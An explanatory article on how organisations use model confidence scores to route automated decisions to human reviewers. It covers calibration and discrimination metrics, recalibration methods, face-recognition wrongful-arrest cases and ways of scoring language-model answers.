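# Confidence scores, ensembles and human review in automated decisions

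## What a confidence score does in an automated decision

In automated decision-making, a computer model settles individual cases that an employee would otherwise settle. Insurers use models to decide whether to pay a claim, social networks to decide whether a reported post breaks their rules, and banks to decide whether a passport photo and a selfie show the same face. Most organisations act immediately on only some of their model's answers and pass the rest to a person. They usually choose which answers to pass on by using a confidence score, a number that comes with each answer and indicates how far to trust it.

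### From the model's answer to the review queue

The model's answer to a case, such as "pay this claim", comes with a *confidence score*, a number from 0 to 1 meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. The organisation compares the score with a *threshold* it has set in advance, ideally by weighing the harm errors cause against the staff time review takes. If the score is at or above the threshold, the organisation acts on the answer without review. Otherwise, the case waits in the *review queue* for a *reviewer*, a person who can confirm or change the answer before it takes effect.

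*Deferral* means passing a case from the model to a reviewer. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the organisation decides without review, so raising the threshold tends to lower coverage and lengthen the queue. The process often ends with a *decision report*, a record or letter that states the decision, the reasons for it and, sometimes, the system's confidence.

Sayin, Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, write that business software generally filters a model's answers by confidence before acting on them. They base this on experience (one of them works at the software company ServiceNow), not a survey. In their customer support example, a model reads a request and starts the matching procedure. Passing the customer to a human agent is a modest failure, but misreading the request and starting the wrong procedure is worse, so companies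 filter the answers first.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells a review tool that works with its image-recognition service. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, a customer can send human reviewers every prediction below a chosen confidence threshold, or a random percentage of all predictions. The random sample includes high-scoring cases that a threshold would never send to a person.

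Sending a case to human review does not guarantee that the reviewer will correct an error. Reviewers make mistakes, including *overreliance*, which means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong.

### The probability of fraud and the confidence in an answer

Many models put out the probability of an outcome, which is easy to mistake for a confidence score. Suppose a model gives a claim a 0.02 probability of fraud. The number is low, but the answer that follows from it, "genuine", has a 0.98 chance of being right. A claim with a 0.5 probability of fraud is the doubtful one, because either answer amounts to a coin toss. Where there are two possible answers and the model picks the likelier, the confidence c follows from the probability p:

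c = max(p, 1 − p)

The confidence score c runs from 0.5 to 1, and a single threshold on c is equivalent to a pair of thresholds on the probability p. An insurer that acts only when confidence is at least 0.9 acts on claims whose fraud probability is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, and reviews the rest.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes the process with two thresholds. Cases below the lower threshold automatically get the negative answer, cases at or above the upper one automatically get the positive answer, and people review the rest. If p is the probability that the positive answer is correct, the value of reviewing a case is min{p, 1 − p}, the chance that the automatic answer would have been wrong. A review therefore corrects an error half the time at p = 0.5, but only once in fifty times at p = 0.02 or 0.98.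 The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, that reviewers never err, and that the goal is accuracy alone, so wrongly paying a claim is as bad as wrongly refusing one.

An organisation that confuses the two numbers will send the wrong cases to its staff. If it applies the rule "review anything under 0.9" to the fraud probability, its staff will review claims at 0.02, which hardly need it. If it reviews only claims above 0.5, it will pay a claim at 0.49 without anyone seeing it.

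How many cases go to human review depends on the model and the cases as well as on the thresholds. Muric and Minton found that their system for entity resolution (deciding whether two records describe the same thing) produced probabilities mostly close to 0 or 1. A system like that can send a wide range of middle scores to review and still have a fairly short queue.

### An insurer with 10,000 claims a day

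Take an invented insurer that receives 10,000 claims a day. Its model answers "pay" or "refuse" and is right on 80% of them. It scores 6,000 claims at 0.95 and 4,000 at 0.575, and both scores are accurate:

| Confidence score | Claims | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 |
| 0.575 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 1,700 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The scores here measure the model's confidence in its answer, whether it refuses or pays the claim. The 0.575 group can therefore include claims with a fraud probability of 0.575, which the model refuses, and claims with a fraud probability of 0.425, which it pays.

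A wrong decision costs the insurer $200 and a review costs $6. Reviewers are wrong on 4% of the claims they see. For simplicity, this example assumes that the rate is the same for easy and hard claims, and that a wrong payment costs as much as a wrong refusal.

If the insurer acts on every answer, its 2,000 errors cost $400,000 a day. With a threshold of 0.9, it acts on the 6,000 high-scoring claims, a coverage of 60%, and sends the other 4,000 to reviewers. The high-scoring claims still contain 300 errors, and the reviewers leave 160 errors in the claims they check. Those 460 errors cost $92,000 and the reviews cost $24,000, for a daily total of $116,000.

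If the same reviewers instead check 4,000 claims drawn at random, the 6,000 unreviewed claims contain 1,200 errors, and the reviewers again leave 160 errors in the claims they check. The total cost is $296,000 a day. The number and quality of reviews are unchanged, so the score saves this insurer $180,000 a day at this level of review.

That financial benefit depends on two properties of the score, and it can have either without the other. *Calibration* is how closely scores match outcomes. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, which an organisation can check once it knows the outcomes of enough cases. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. If the model scored all 10,000 claims at 0.80, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help in choosing claims for review. If it scored the stronger group at 0.99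 and the weaker at 0.90, it would rank the claims as well as before, but all of them would now pass the 0.9 threshold.

### How organisations lose the score

Sometimes the organisation has no record of the confidence score. Sayin and colleagues point out that some APIs, the interfaces through which customers send cases to a vendor's model, return no confidence level at all. Elsewhere the software returns a score, but the organisation stores only "pay" or "refuse". The insurer would then be unable to pick out the 4,000 weak answers among its 10,000 today, or to check the scores against outcomes next year.

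In other organisations, staff can see the score, but it doesn't affect where a case goes. A clerk may see 0.575 beside an answer and still process it the same way as one at 0.95. On the insurer's figures, acting on every answer costs $400,000 whether or not staff can see the scores.

Averaging can also remove the information. The insurer's mean score for the day is 0.80, and a manager who sees only that figure cannot tell that it combines two very different groups. The same thing happens within a single case when an organisation uses an *ensemble*, which combines the answers of several models or several runs of one model. Suppose one model answers "pay" with a confidence of 0.95 and another answers "refuse" with a confidence of 0.95. The average confidence is 0.95, well over the threshold, yet one of the models must be wrong. Averaging their fraud probabilities instead (0.05 and 0.95) gives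 0.5, which sends the claim to a reviewer. But a reviewer who sees only the 0.5 cannot tell whether the models disagreed sharply or both gave probabilities near 0.5.

### Face recognition without a threshold

In one well-documented example from police work, the score had no effect on routing. Amazon Rekognition, the AWS image-recognition service, can compare a photograph of a face with a stored collection and return a similarity score from 0 to 100 for each candidate. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* explains that the customer, not the service, decides whether two faces match, using a similarity threshold, human judgment, or both.

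In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition service on members of Congress, using the default settings. The ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Amazon replied that the default settings were wrong for police work. On the day the results were released, it said that it guided police to a threshold of 95%, according to the timeline in ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. But a day later it gave the default as 80% and recommended 99%, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99 or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*.

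Early in 2019 Gizmodo asked the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, whether it followed this advice. "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold," a spokesperson replied. A source familiar with the office's set-up said the score played no part in any decision. *About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says the system gave investigators a ranked list of the likeliest faces, however low the scores, and that Amazon had worked with the office to develop the system. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reports that more than 150 officers ran over a thousand searches in a year.

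The office had a reasonable defence. It treated every result as a lead, and its policy barred investigators from acting on a lead alone, so in the terms above its coverage was zero. A 99% threshold would also have discarded a correct identification that one of the office's own slides showed at 96.03%. Gizmodo found no evidence that the office had abused the system. Still, a list with no minimum score always has somebody at the top, even when the wanted person is not in the collection. POGO compares this with an identity parade, where good practice is to warn the witness that the culprit may be absent.

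Amazon has since withdrawn from most of this market. In June 2020 it announced a one-year moratorium on police use (*We are implementing a one year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*), which it extended indefinitely in May 2021. Computer Weekly later reported that a Justice Department inventory that came to light in January 2024 listed the FBI as a Rekognition user, but Amazon denied having relaxed the moratorium. AWS's service terms, updated in May 2026, still bar police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. When other law enforcement agencies use it to help make decisions that could affect someone's civil liberties, the terms require a trained person to examine the evidence independently and make the decision.

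Police forces went on using other systems, and several wrongful-arrest suits now concern what officers did with the results. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen. An investigator at another agency ran the grainy pictures through a face recognition system and reported a "93% match" to Robert Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. A restaurant employee had also picked his photo from a lineup, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026), so Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it calls the hit the only evidence against him. But the software had selected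 Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, so the employee's identification added less evidence than it might seem.

A threshold would not have corrected the misreading of the 93% score. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* reports Dillon's argument that such a score measures the similarity of two images, not the likelihood that a person committed a crime. The score can't even be read as confidence that the images show the same man until someone has checked how often matches scored at 93% are correct with pictures of that quality. The chance that a match is correct also depends on who is in the database. Dillon's lawyers note that if the culprit is missing from it, every candidate is wrong, whatever the scores. AWS similarly warns about its own product, in *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*,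 that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match.

Reports of the lawsuit in June 2026 put the number of known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States at no fewer than 14 or 15. Angela Lipps of Tennessee, who spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, later filed another suit. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she alleges that a detective sought a warrant based on a face recognition result without corroborating it. In both cases, written police policy already allowed such results to be used only as leads.

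The same was true in Florence, Kentucky, according to a complaint by Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police there arrested him in 2024 for a check fraud he did not commit. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective immunity at this stage, without deciding liability.

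## Testing whether a confidence score can be trusted

To test a confidence score, an organisation compares it with the right answers for a set of past cases. A full test covers both calibration and discrimination. If a vendor reports only calibration, the buyer cannot tell whether the score can be used to route cases.

### Choosing the test cases

The model must not have seen the test cases during training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how a large neural network (a model made of many layers of adjustable numbers) can learn to classify almost every training case correctly, after which further training raises its confidence. The high scores look justified on the training cases but may not be justified on new ones.

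The sample also has to cover the whole range of scores. An insurer tends to learn the right answer only for claims that somebody has looked into, and these are the claims that score below the 0.9 threshold. Testing only those claims would not show whether the scores can be trusted for claims settled without review. So suppose the invented insurer takes all 10,000 claims from one day and has experienced adjusters establish the right answer for each. A random sample would cost less to review, but using a full day keeps the arithmetic simple.

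If the insurer also wants to correct its scores or pick a threshold, it should do that on one part of the sample and run the test on the rest, because a threshold tends to look better on the cases used to choose it. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) chose a threshold meant to give 97% accuracy, but one of their scores reached only 94.2% on new answers, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended one.

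### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a *reliability diagram*, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence score, for example 0.9 to 1.0, and plots each bin's accuracy (the share of its answers that are right) against its average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

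The insurer's diagram has two points, both on the diagonal, at 0.95 and 0.575. If the scores were inflated to 0.99 and 0.90, as in the earlier example, the accuracies would stay the same, so the first point would sit slightly below the diagonal and the second far below it. The diagram does not show how many cases each point represents, so testers often draw a histogram of the scores beside it.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between score and accuracy:

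ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, a_b is the bin's accuracy and c_b is its average score. For the overconfident version of the insurer's score, ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.154, so the scores are off by about 15 percentage points on average. The insurer's actual score has an ECE of zero, but so would a score of 0.8 for every claim.

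ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a signed gap, the average score minus the accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model.

### What bins and small samples do to the result

The diagram and the ECE both change with the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted a set of only 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different.

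Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose 500 answers score 0.92 and 98% of them are right, while another 500 score 0.98 and 92% are right. In a single bin from 0.9 to 1.0, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.95. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore zero, although every score is off by six percentage points and the higher-scoring answers are right less often.

Narrow bins can instead exaggerate miscalibration, because they hold few cases. If the true accuracy in a bin is 80%, the observed accuracy of 100 answers will differ from it by about 3 points on average, by chance alone. With ten answers, the average difference is about 10 points. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these differences don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated score will look miscalibrated on a small sample.

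The choice of bins can reverse a finding. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared image models from one family and found that the more accurate ones had either higher or lower ECE, depending on the number of bins. They used 100 bins with equal numbers of cases, whereas Guo and colleagues had used 15 bins of equal width. The difference between an ECE of 0.04 in one paper and 0.05 in another may therefore come only from the binning.

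A rough formula can be used to estimate how many labelled cases a test needs. If a group's true accuracy is a and the tester has n labelled cases from it, the observed accuracy will fall within about 2 × √(a(1 − a)/n) of the true accuracy 95% of the time. To measure the accuracy of its 0.95 group to within two percentage points, the insurer needs about 475 claims. It needs about 2,440 for the 0.575 group, because outcomes vary more when accuracy is closer to 50%.

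Dimitriadis and colleagues use the data to set the bins. Their method merges neighbouring scores wherever accuracy would otherwise fall as the score rises. It can also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far from the diagonal a perfectly calibrated score might fall by chance, given the number of cases. Points inside the band are not evidence of miscalibration.

### The Brier score and its three parts

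The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

The Brier score is the average of (c_i − y_i)² over all answers, where c_i is the confidence score for answer i and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer scored 0.95 adds 0.90 to the sum being averaged, and one scored 0.575 adds 0.33. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and overstating or understating it gives a worse one.

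A single Brier score still mixes calibration with discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The derivation is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out step by step. Take all the answers that share a score c, and let a be the proportion of them that are right. Their average squared error is a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c², which rearranges to (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The tester then averages over the groups. If w is a group's share of all cases and ā is the accuracy over all of them, the a(1 − a) terms average to ā(1 − ā) − Σ w(a − ā)². That gives the three parts:

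- reliability = Σ w(c − a)²
- resolution = Σ w(a − ā)²
- uncertainty = ā(1 − ā)

"Reliability" is a confusing name, because it measures miscalibration and its best value is zero. Resolution is larger when the score sorts the cases into groups with very different accuracies. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so it is the same for every confidence score applied to the same answers. The split is exact when scores take a limited number of distinct values, as the insurer's do. When every case has its own score, the tester must first group the scores into bins, which leaves a small remainder.

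The insurer's model is right on 80% of claims, so uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose it scored every claim at 0.8. All the claims would fall into one group, whose accuracy would equal both its score and the overall accuracy, so reliability and resolution would both be zero and the Brier score would be 0.16.

The two-band score also has a reliability term of zero, but its resolution is

0.6 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.4 × (0.575 − 0.80)² = 0.034

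Its Brier score is 0.16 − 0.034 = 0.126. Of the two, only this score can route cases.

The overconfident version, with scores of 0.99 and 0.90, has the same resolution and a reliability term of 0.043. Its Brier score is 0.169, worse than the constant score's. An insurer that chose by Brier score alone would discard the overconfident score, which can rank claims, and keep the constant one, which can't. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states that a useful forecast needs a resolution larger than its reliability term. That rule is sensible for forecasts that people use without adjustment, but it is too strict for routing, since an organisation can usually reduce the reliability term afterwards.

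### ROC-AUC and the risk-coverage curve

Discrimination has its own measures. The most common is *ROC-AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of right answers at or above it against the share of wrong answers at or above it. The area has a simpler meaning. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. ROC-AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with half credit for a tie, as Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, define it:

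ROC-AUC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

The 0.95 group contains 71.25% of the insurer's 8,000 right answers, and the 0.575 group contains 85% of its 2,000 wrong answers. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer scores higher in 0.7125 × 0.85 = 60.6% of pairs. Another 35.1% of pairs tie. Each tie counts as half, which adds 17.6 percentage points and gives a ROC-AUC of 0.78. A constant score ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as random guessing.

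A vendor may quote a ROC-AUC that measures how well the fraud probability separates fraudulent from genuine claims. A buyer who wants to route cases should instead ask for the ROC-AUC that measures how well the confidence score separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds, but an organisation will use one of them. The *risk-coverage curve* is closer to the actual decision. The tester ranks the answers from most to least confident and accepts them in that order. At each step, the tester notes the coverage and the *selective risk*, which is the error rate among the answers accepted so far:

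selective risk = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The insurer's curve is flat at 5% up to 60% coverage, then climbs to 20% as lower-scored claims are included. This climb is based on picking at random among claims with equal scores, which is also how *ShiftGuard* (2026) treats ties. A threshold can't separate claims with equal scores, so this insurer has only two useful settings, 60% and 100% coverage.

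Averaging the selective risk over all n steps gives the area under the curve, AURC, for which lower is better:

AURC = (1/n) Σ R_k

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average over all k of R_k, the selective risk after accepting the k most confident answers. For the insurer it is about 0.085. A constant score accepts claims in arbitrary order, so its risk stays at 20% at every coverage level and its AURC is 0.20. Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC above zero, because a model that is wrong on 20% of claims must start accepting errors once coverage passes 80%. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts this unavoidable part, which is about 0.021 for the insurer.

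| Scores for the stronger and weaker claims | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | ROC-AUC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| 0.95 and 0.575 | 0 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.126 | 0.78 | 0.085 |
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.154 | 0.043 | 0.034 | 0.169 | 0.78 | 0.085 |

For an organisation with a fixed error target, the most practical measure is the coverage it can reach while meeting that target. Two scores with the same ROC-AUC can differ considerably in coverage, because coverage under a strict target depends on the few errors near the top of the ranking. In Alves and Vermeersch's language-model tests, three scores with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 covered between 9% and 23% of answers at 95% accuracy.

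### Correcting a miscalibrated score

An organisation can often improve calibration without changing the model. It uses labelled cases to fit a function that converts each score into a better calibrated one, then applies that function to the scores of new cases. The three usual methods differ in how flexible the function is.

*Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

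new score = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

The logit, ln(c/(1 − c)), maps scores between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps them back. Fitting means finding the a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. For the overconfident insurer, a ≈ 1.10 and b ≈ −2.12 turn 0.99 into 0.95 and 0.90 into 0.575. The fit is exact only because it has two adjustable numbers and two groups to match.

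*Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw outputs by a single adjustable number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. This never changes which answer scores highest, but a T above 1 pulls every score towards uncertainty. With two possible answers, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. No single T can correct the scores of both of the insurer's groups. The best T is about 2.1, which gives scores of roughly 0.898 and 0.739, so the stronger group is now underconfident and the weaker one still overconfident. Both scores also fall below the 0.9 threshold, so all 10,000 claims would go to review.

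*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never falls as the score rises, keeping it as close to the outcomes as possible. Suppose equal numbers of answers score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and their accuracies are 58%, 75% and 71%. The last two accuracies are in the wrong order, so the method pools those groups and assigns both 73%. For the insurer it returns 0.95 and 0.575. Because the method assumes no particular curve, it can fit noise more easily in a small sample. Dimitriadis and colleagues run the same procedure on the test data itself to choose bins. But *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that an organisation that uses it to produce new scores has to test those scores on separate cases.

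For a two-answer model, all these corrections are monotonic, meaning a higher old score never becomes a lower new one, so they leave discrimination roughly unchanged. Resolution depends on how the score groups the cases and how accurate each group is, and relabelling a group from 0.90 to 0.575 changes neither. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about the risk-coverage curve, which stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the score. If the score is 0.8 for every claim, a correction can only produce another constant.

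Recalibration usually keeps cases in the same order, with two small exceptions. Isotonic regression creates ties, and where it merges groups that were in the wrong order, ROC-AUC can rise slightly. Temperature scaling can also reorder cases when there are three or more possible answers. For example, suppose one case has probabilities of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01, and another has 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. At T = 0.5 their confidence scores become 0.55 and 0.67, so the second case now ranks above the first. Neither effect will fix a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

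An organisation comparing several scores should therefore look at discrimination first. Platt scaling cut the ECE of Alves and Vermeersch's best-ranking score from 0.22 to 0.006 and left its ROC-AUC unchanged. If the organisation chooses its threshold by measuring accuracy on labelled cases, a strictly increasing correction won't change which cases go to review. The correction matters when someone sets the threshold by reading the score as a probability, or shows that probability to a reviewer.

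*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) describes a model that marks blood vessels in images of the retina and passes doubtful pixels to a person. Temperature scaling did not improve the choice of pixels. However, it also barely changed ECE, which stayed at 0.038 with one method and rose from 0.037 to 0.039 with the other, and this weakens the evidence. The argument from ranking is a better reason to expect the result.

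### Are neural networks overconfident?

Much of the current interest in calibration goes back to a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues. A 2005 study had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on tasks with two possible answers. Guo and colleagues tested newer networks on images and documents and found that ECE was mostly between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, a five-layer network of a 1990s design had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53% and its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

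They linked the problem to larger networks and changes in training methods, but did not claim to have proved the cause. In one training run, the network's probabilities got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.26%, compared with 4.99% for isotonic regression.

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no general trend towards overconfidence in modern networks, although many people had inferred one from the earlier results. Several of the newest families were both accurate and well calibrated, and a network's design seemed to affect calibration more than its size or the amount of training data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) then found still newer models that were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of test photographs but had an ECE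 of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older model with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of 0.038.

Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, and the isotonic method did better still across all the models, reversing the 2017 ranking. Hekler and colleagues used a version of isotonic regression that leaves the model's answers unchanged, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that such corrections can make calibration worse when the images change severely. Their main comparison covers only six types of model, and all three studies rely heavily on photographs. An insurer cannot learn from these studies whether its own claims model is overconfident or underconfident, but it can see this in a reliability diagram of that model.

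Better calibration is also a poor reason to accept a less accurate model. Minderer and colleagues compared two image models that could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every rate of declining up to 70%.

### Calibration that fails for one group

A score can be calibrated over all cases and wrong for some kinds of them. Suppose the insurer's 6,000 claims at 0.95 consist of 5,000 motor claims and 1,000 travel claims:

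| Claims scored 0.95 | Number | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 5,000 | 4,850 | 97% |
| Travel | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |
| All | 6,000 | 5,700 | 95% |

The reliability diagram shows a point on the diagonal, and the expected calibration error is zero. Yet the error rate for travel customers is 15%, three times the 5% implied by the score. They make up a sixth of these claims but account for half the errors. Every claim scores above the threshold, so no reviewer sees any of these errors.

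The insurer has to recalibrate the score separately for each type of claim, because the motor and travel claims have the same score and a single correction would give both the same new one. Travel claims then score 0.85, fall below the threshold and go to review. Without review, their 150 errors cost $30,000 a day. Reviewing them costs $6,000 and leaves 40 errors worth $8,000, so the insurer's total daily cost drops from $116,000 to $100,000. Unlike a single monotonic correction, the separate corrections also improve the ranking, because they add information about the type of claim that the original score missed.

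Pooled results can hide poor performance on a small group. In Alves and Vermeersch's main test, one of the two question sets supplied only 164 of 10,705 answers. Their best score had a ROC-AUC of 0.88 overall but only 0.62 on that set. Pooling can also let errors in opposite directions offset each other. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that one language model was badly overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions but slightly underconfident on unanswerable ones.

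A sample of 100 labelled travel claims would normally be enough for the insurer to notice its problem. The observed accuracy would usually fall within about 7 points of 85%, which would cast doubt on 95%. Measuring accuracy to within 2 points would take about 1,275 claims, more than a day's supply. The insurer should also decide in advance which groups to check. If it tests 20 groups against a 95% margin of error, an average of one will look miscalibrated by chance, even when the score is accurate for all 20.

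## Getting a confidence score from a language model

A model built to sort claims into "pay" and "refuse" normally gives a probability with each answer. A *language model* instead writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. None of these numbers is the probability that the finished answer is correct. If the invented insurer switched to a language model that reads the claim file and writes "pay" or "refuse" with a reason, it would need another way to get a confidence score.

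There are six common ways to get a confidence score from a language model. Four work straight away, and the other two require a classifier trained on graded answers.

### Scores that need no training

*Token log-probability* uses numbers that the model computes anyway. The organisation averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1:

c = exp((1/N) Σ log p_i)

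Here N is the number of tokens in the answer and p_i is the probability of token i. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.71. The score costs nothing extra, but many vendors do not return token probabilities. It also measures how predictable the wording is, so a correct answer that the model could have worded in several ways may score low. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the answer alone, the ROC-AUC was 0.80, but it fell to 0.64 when they included the explanation and formatting around the answer, which made up four-fifths of the tokens.

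The organisation can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number or in words such as "fairly sure", which someone then has to convert into a number. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But asking for confidence can change the model's answers. On one group of datasets, Alves and Vermeersch's model was right on 65.4% of questions when it gave only an answer and on 60.4% when it also had to give a score.

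A third option is a *judge*, a separate call in which a model reads the question and the answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The judge may be the same model or a different one. This method needs only text, but the organisation pays for a second call. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), a study of financial questions, uses a variant called P(True), in which the model reads its own answer and must reply "true" or "false". The score is the probability of "true" relative to "false". It has a finer scale than a written number but requires access to the probabilities.

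Finally, the organisation can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and measure how often the new answers match the original:

c = matching answers / new answers

One confidence score is the share of new answers that match the model's original answer, so six matches out of eight give a score of 0.75. For longer answers, a variant called *semantic entropy* first groups the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. Measuring agreement requires only the model's text output, but in this example the model has to generate eight more answers for every case. The method also can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Comparing answers from different models is an ensemble method.

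### Scores from a trained classifier

As a language model works through a text, it represents what it has processed as long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. A classifier can learn which patterns in them tend to accompany wrong answers. Alves and Vermeersch used one of the simplest kinds, logistic regression:

c = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the hidden state at the last token, a list of 2,304 standardised numbers. The list w holds a learned weight for each number, b is a learned constant, and σ is the S-shaped function from Platt scaling. Fitting the classifier took less than two minutes once the hidden states were available, and scoring a new answer takes almost no extra computation.

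However, the organisation has to run the model on its own machines, because commercial APIs do not expose hidden states. It also needs graded answers to train on. Alves and Vermeersch used nearly 75,000, which software could grade because the questions came with reference answers. An insurer would have to pay adjusters to determine the right decision for each claim.

An organisation that sees only a model's text can train a classifier on that text instead. Alves and Vermeersch used a small separate model to turn the source passage, the question and the answer into lists of numbers, then trained three classifiers on those lists. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, adapted an existing model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to do the same job. They trained it on 32,419 graded answers from seven language models, including several that customers can reach only through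 an API. A version of their model a tenth the size ranked answers almost as well.

| Source | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Training on graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | Token probabilities | None | No |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | No |
| Judge | Text | One more call | No |
| Agreement across samples | Text | One full answer per sample | No |
| Hidden-state classifier | Hidden states | Almost none | Yes |
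| Text classifier | Text | One pass through a small model | Yes |

Even the sources that need no training require some graded answers, because the organisation still has to test the score and choose a threshold.

### A comparison on one small model

Alves and Vermeersch compared all of these sources except agreement, which they left out because of its cost. They used a small version of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, with 2 billion parameters. It answered 81% of 10,705 test questions correctly. Almost all the questions came from SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. The rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The study also included a *typed-decision model*, a ready-made model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability and writes no text. Here it estimated the probability that each of Gemma's answers was correct.

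For each score, they found the threshold at which the accepted answers were 95% accurate and measured the coverage. They then repeated the exercise on 8,724 questions from six datasets that had played no part in training:

| Score | ROC-AUC | ECE | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text classifiers (three) | 0.80 | 0.23–0.30 | 9.0–22.7% | 0.3–0.4% |
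| Token log-probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Typed-decision model | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.2% | 0% |
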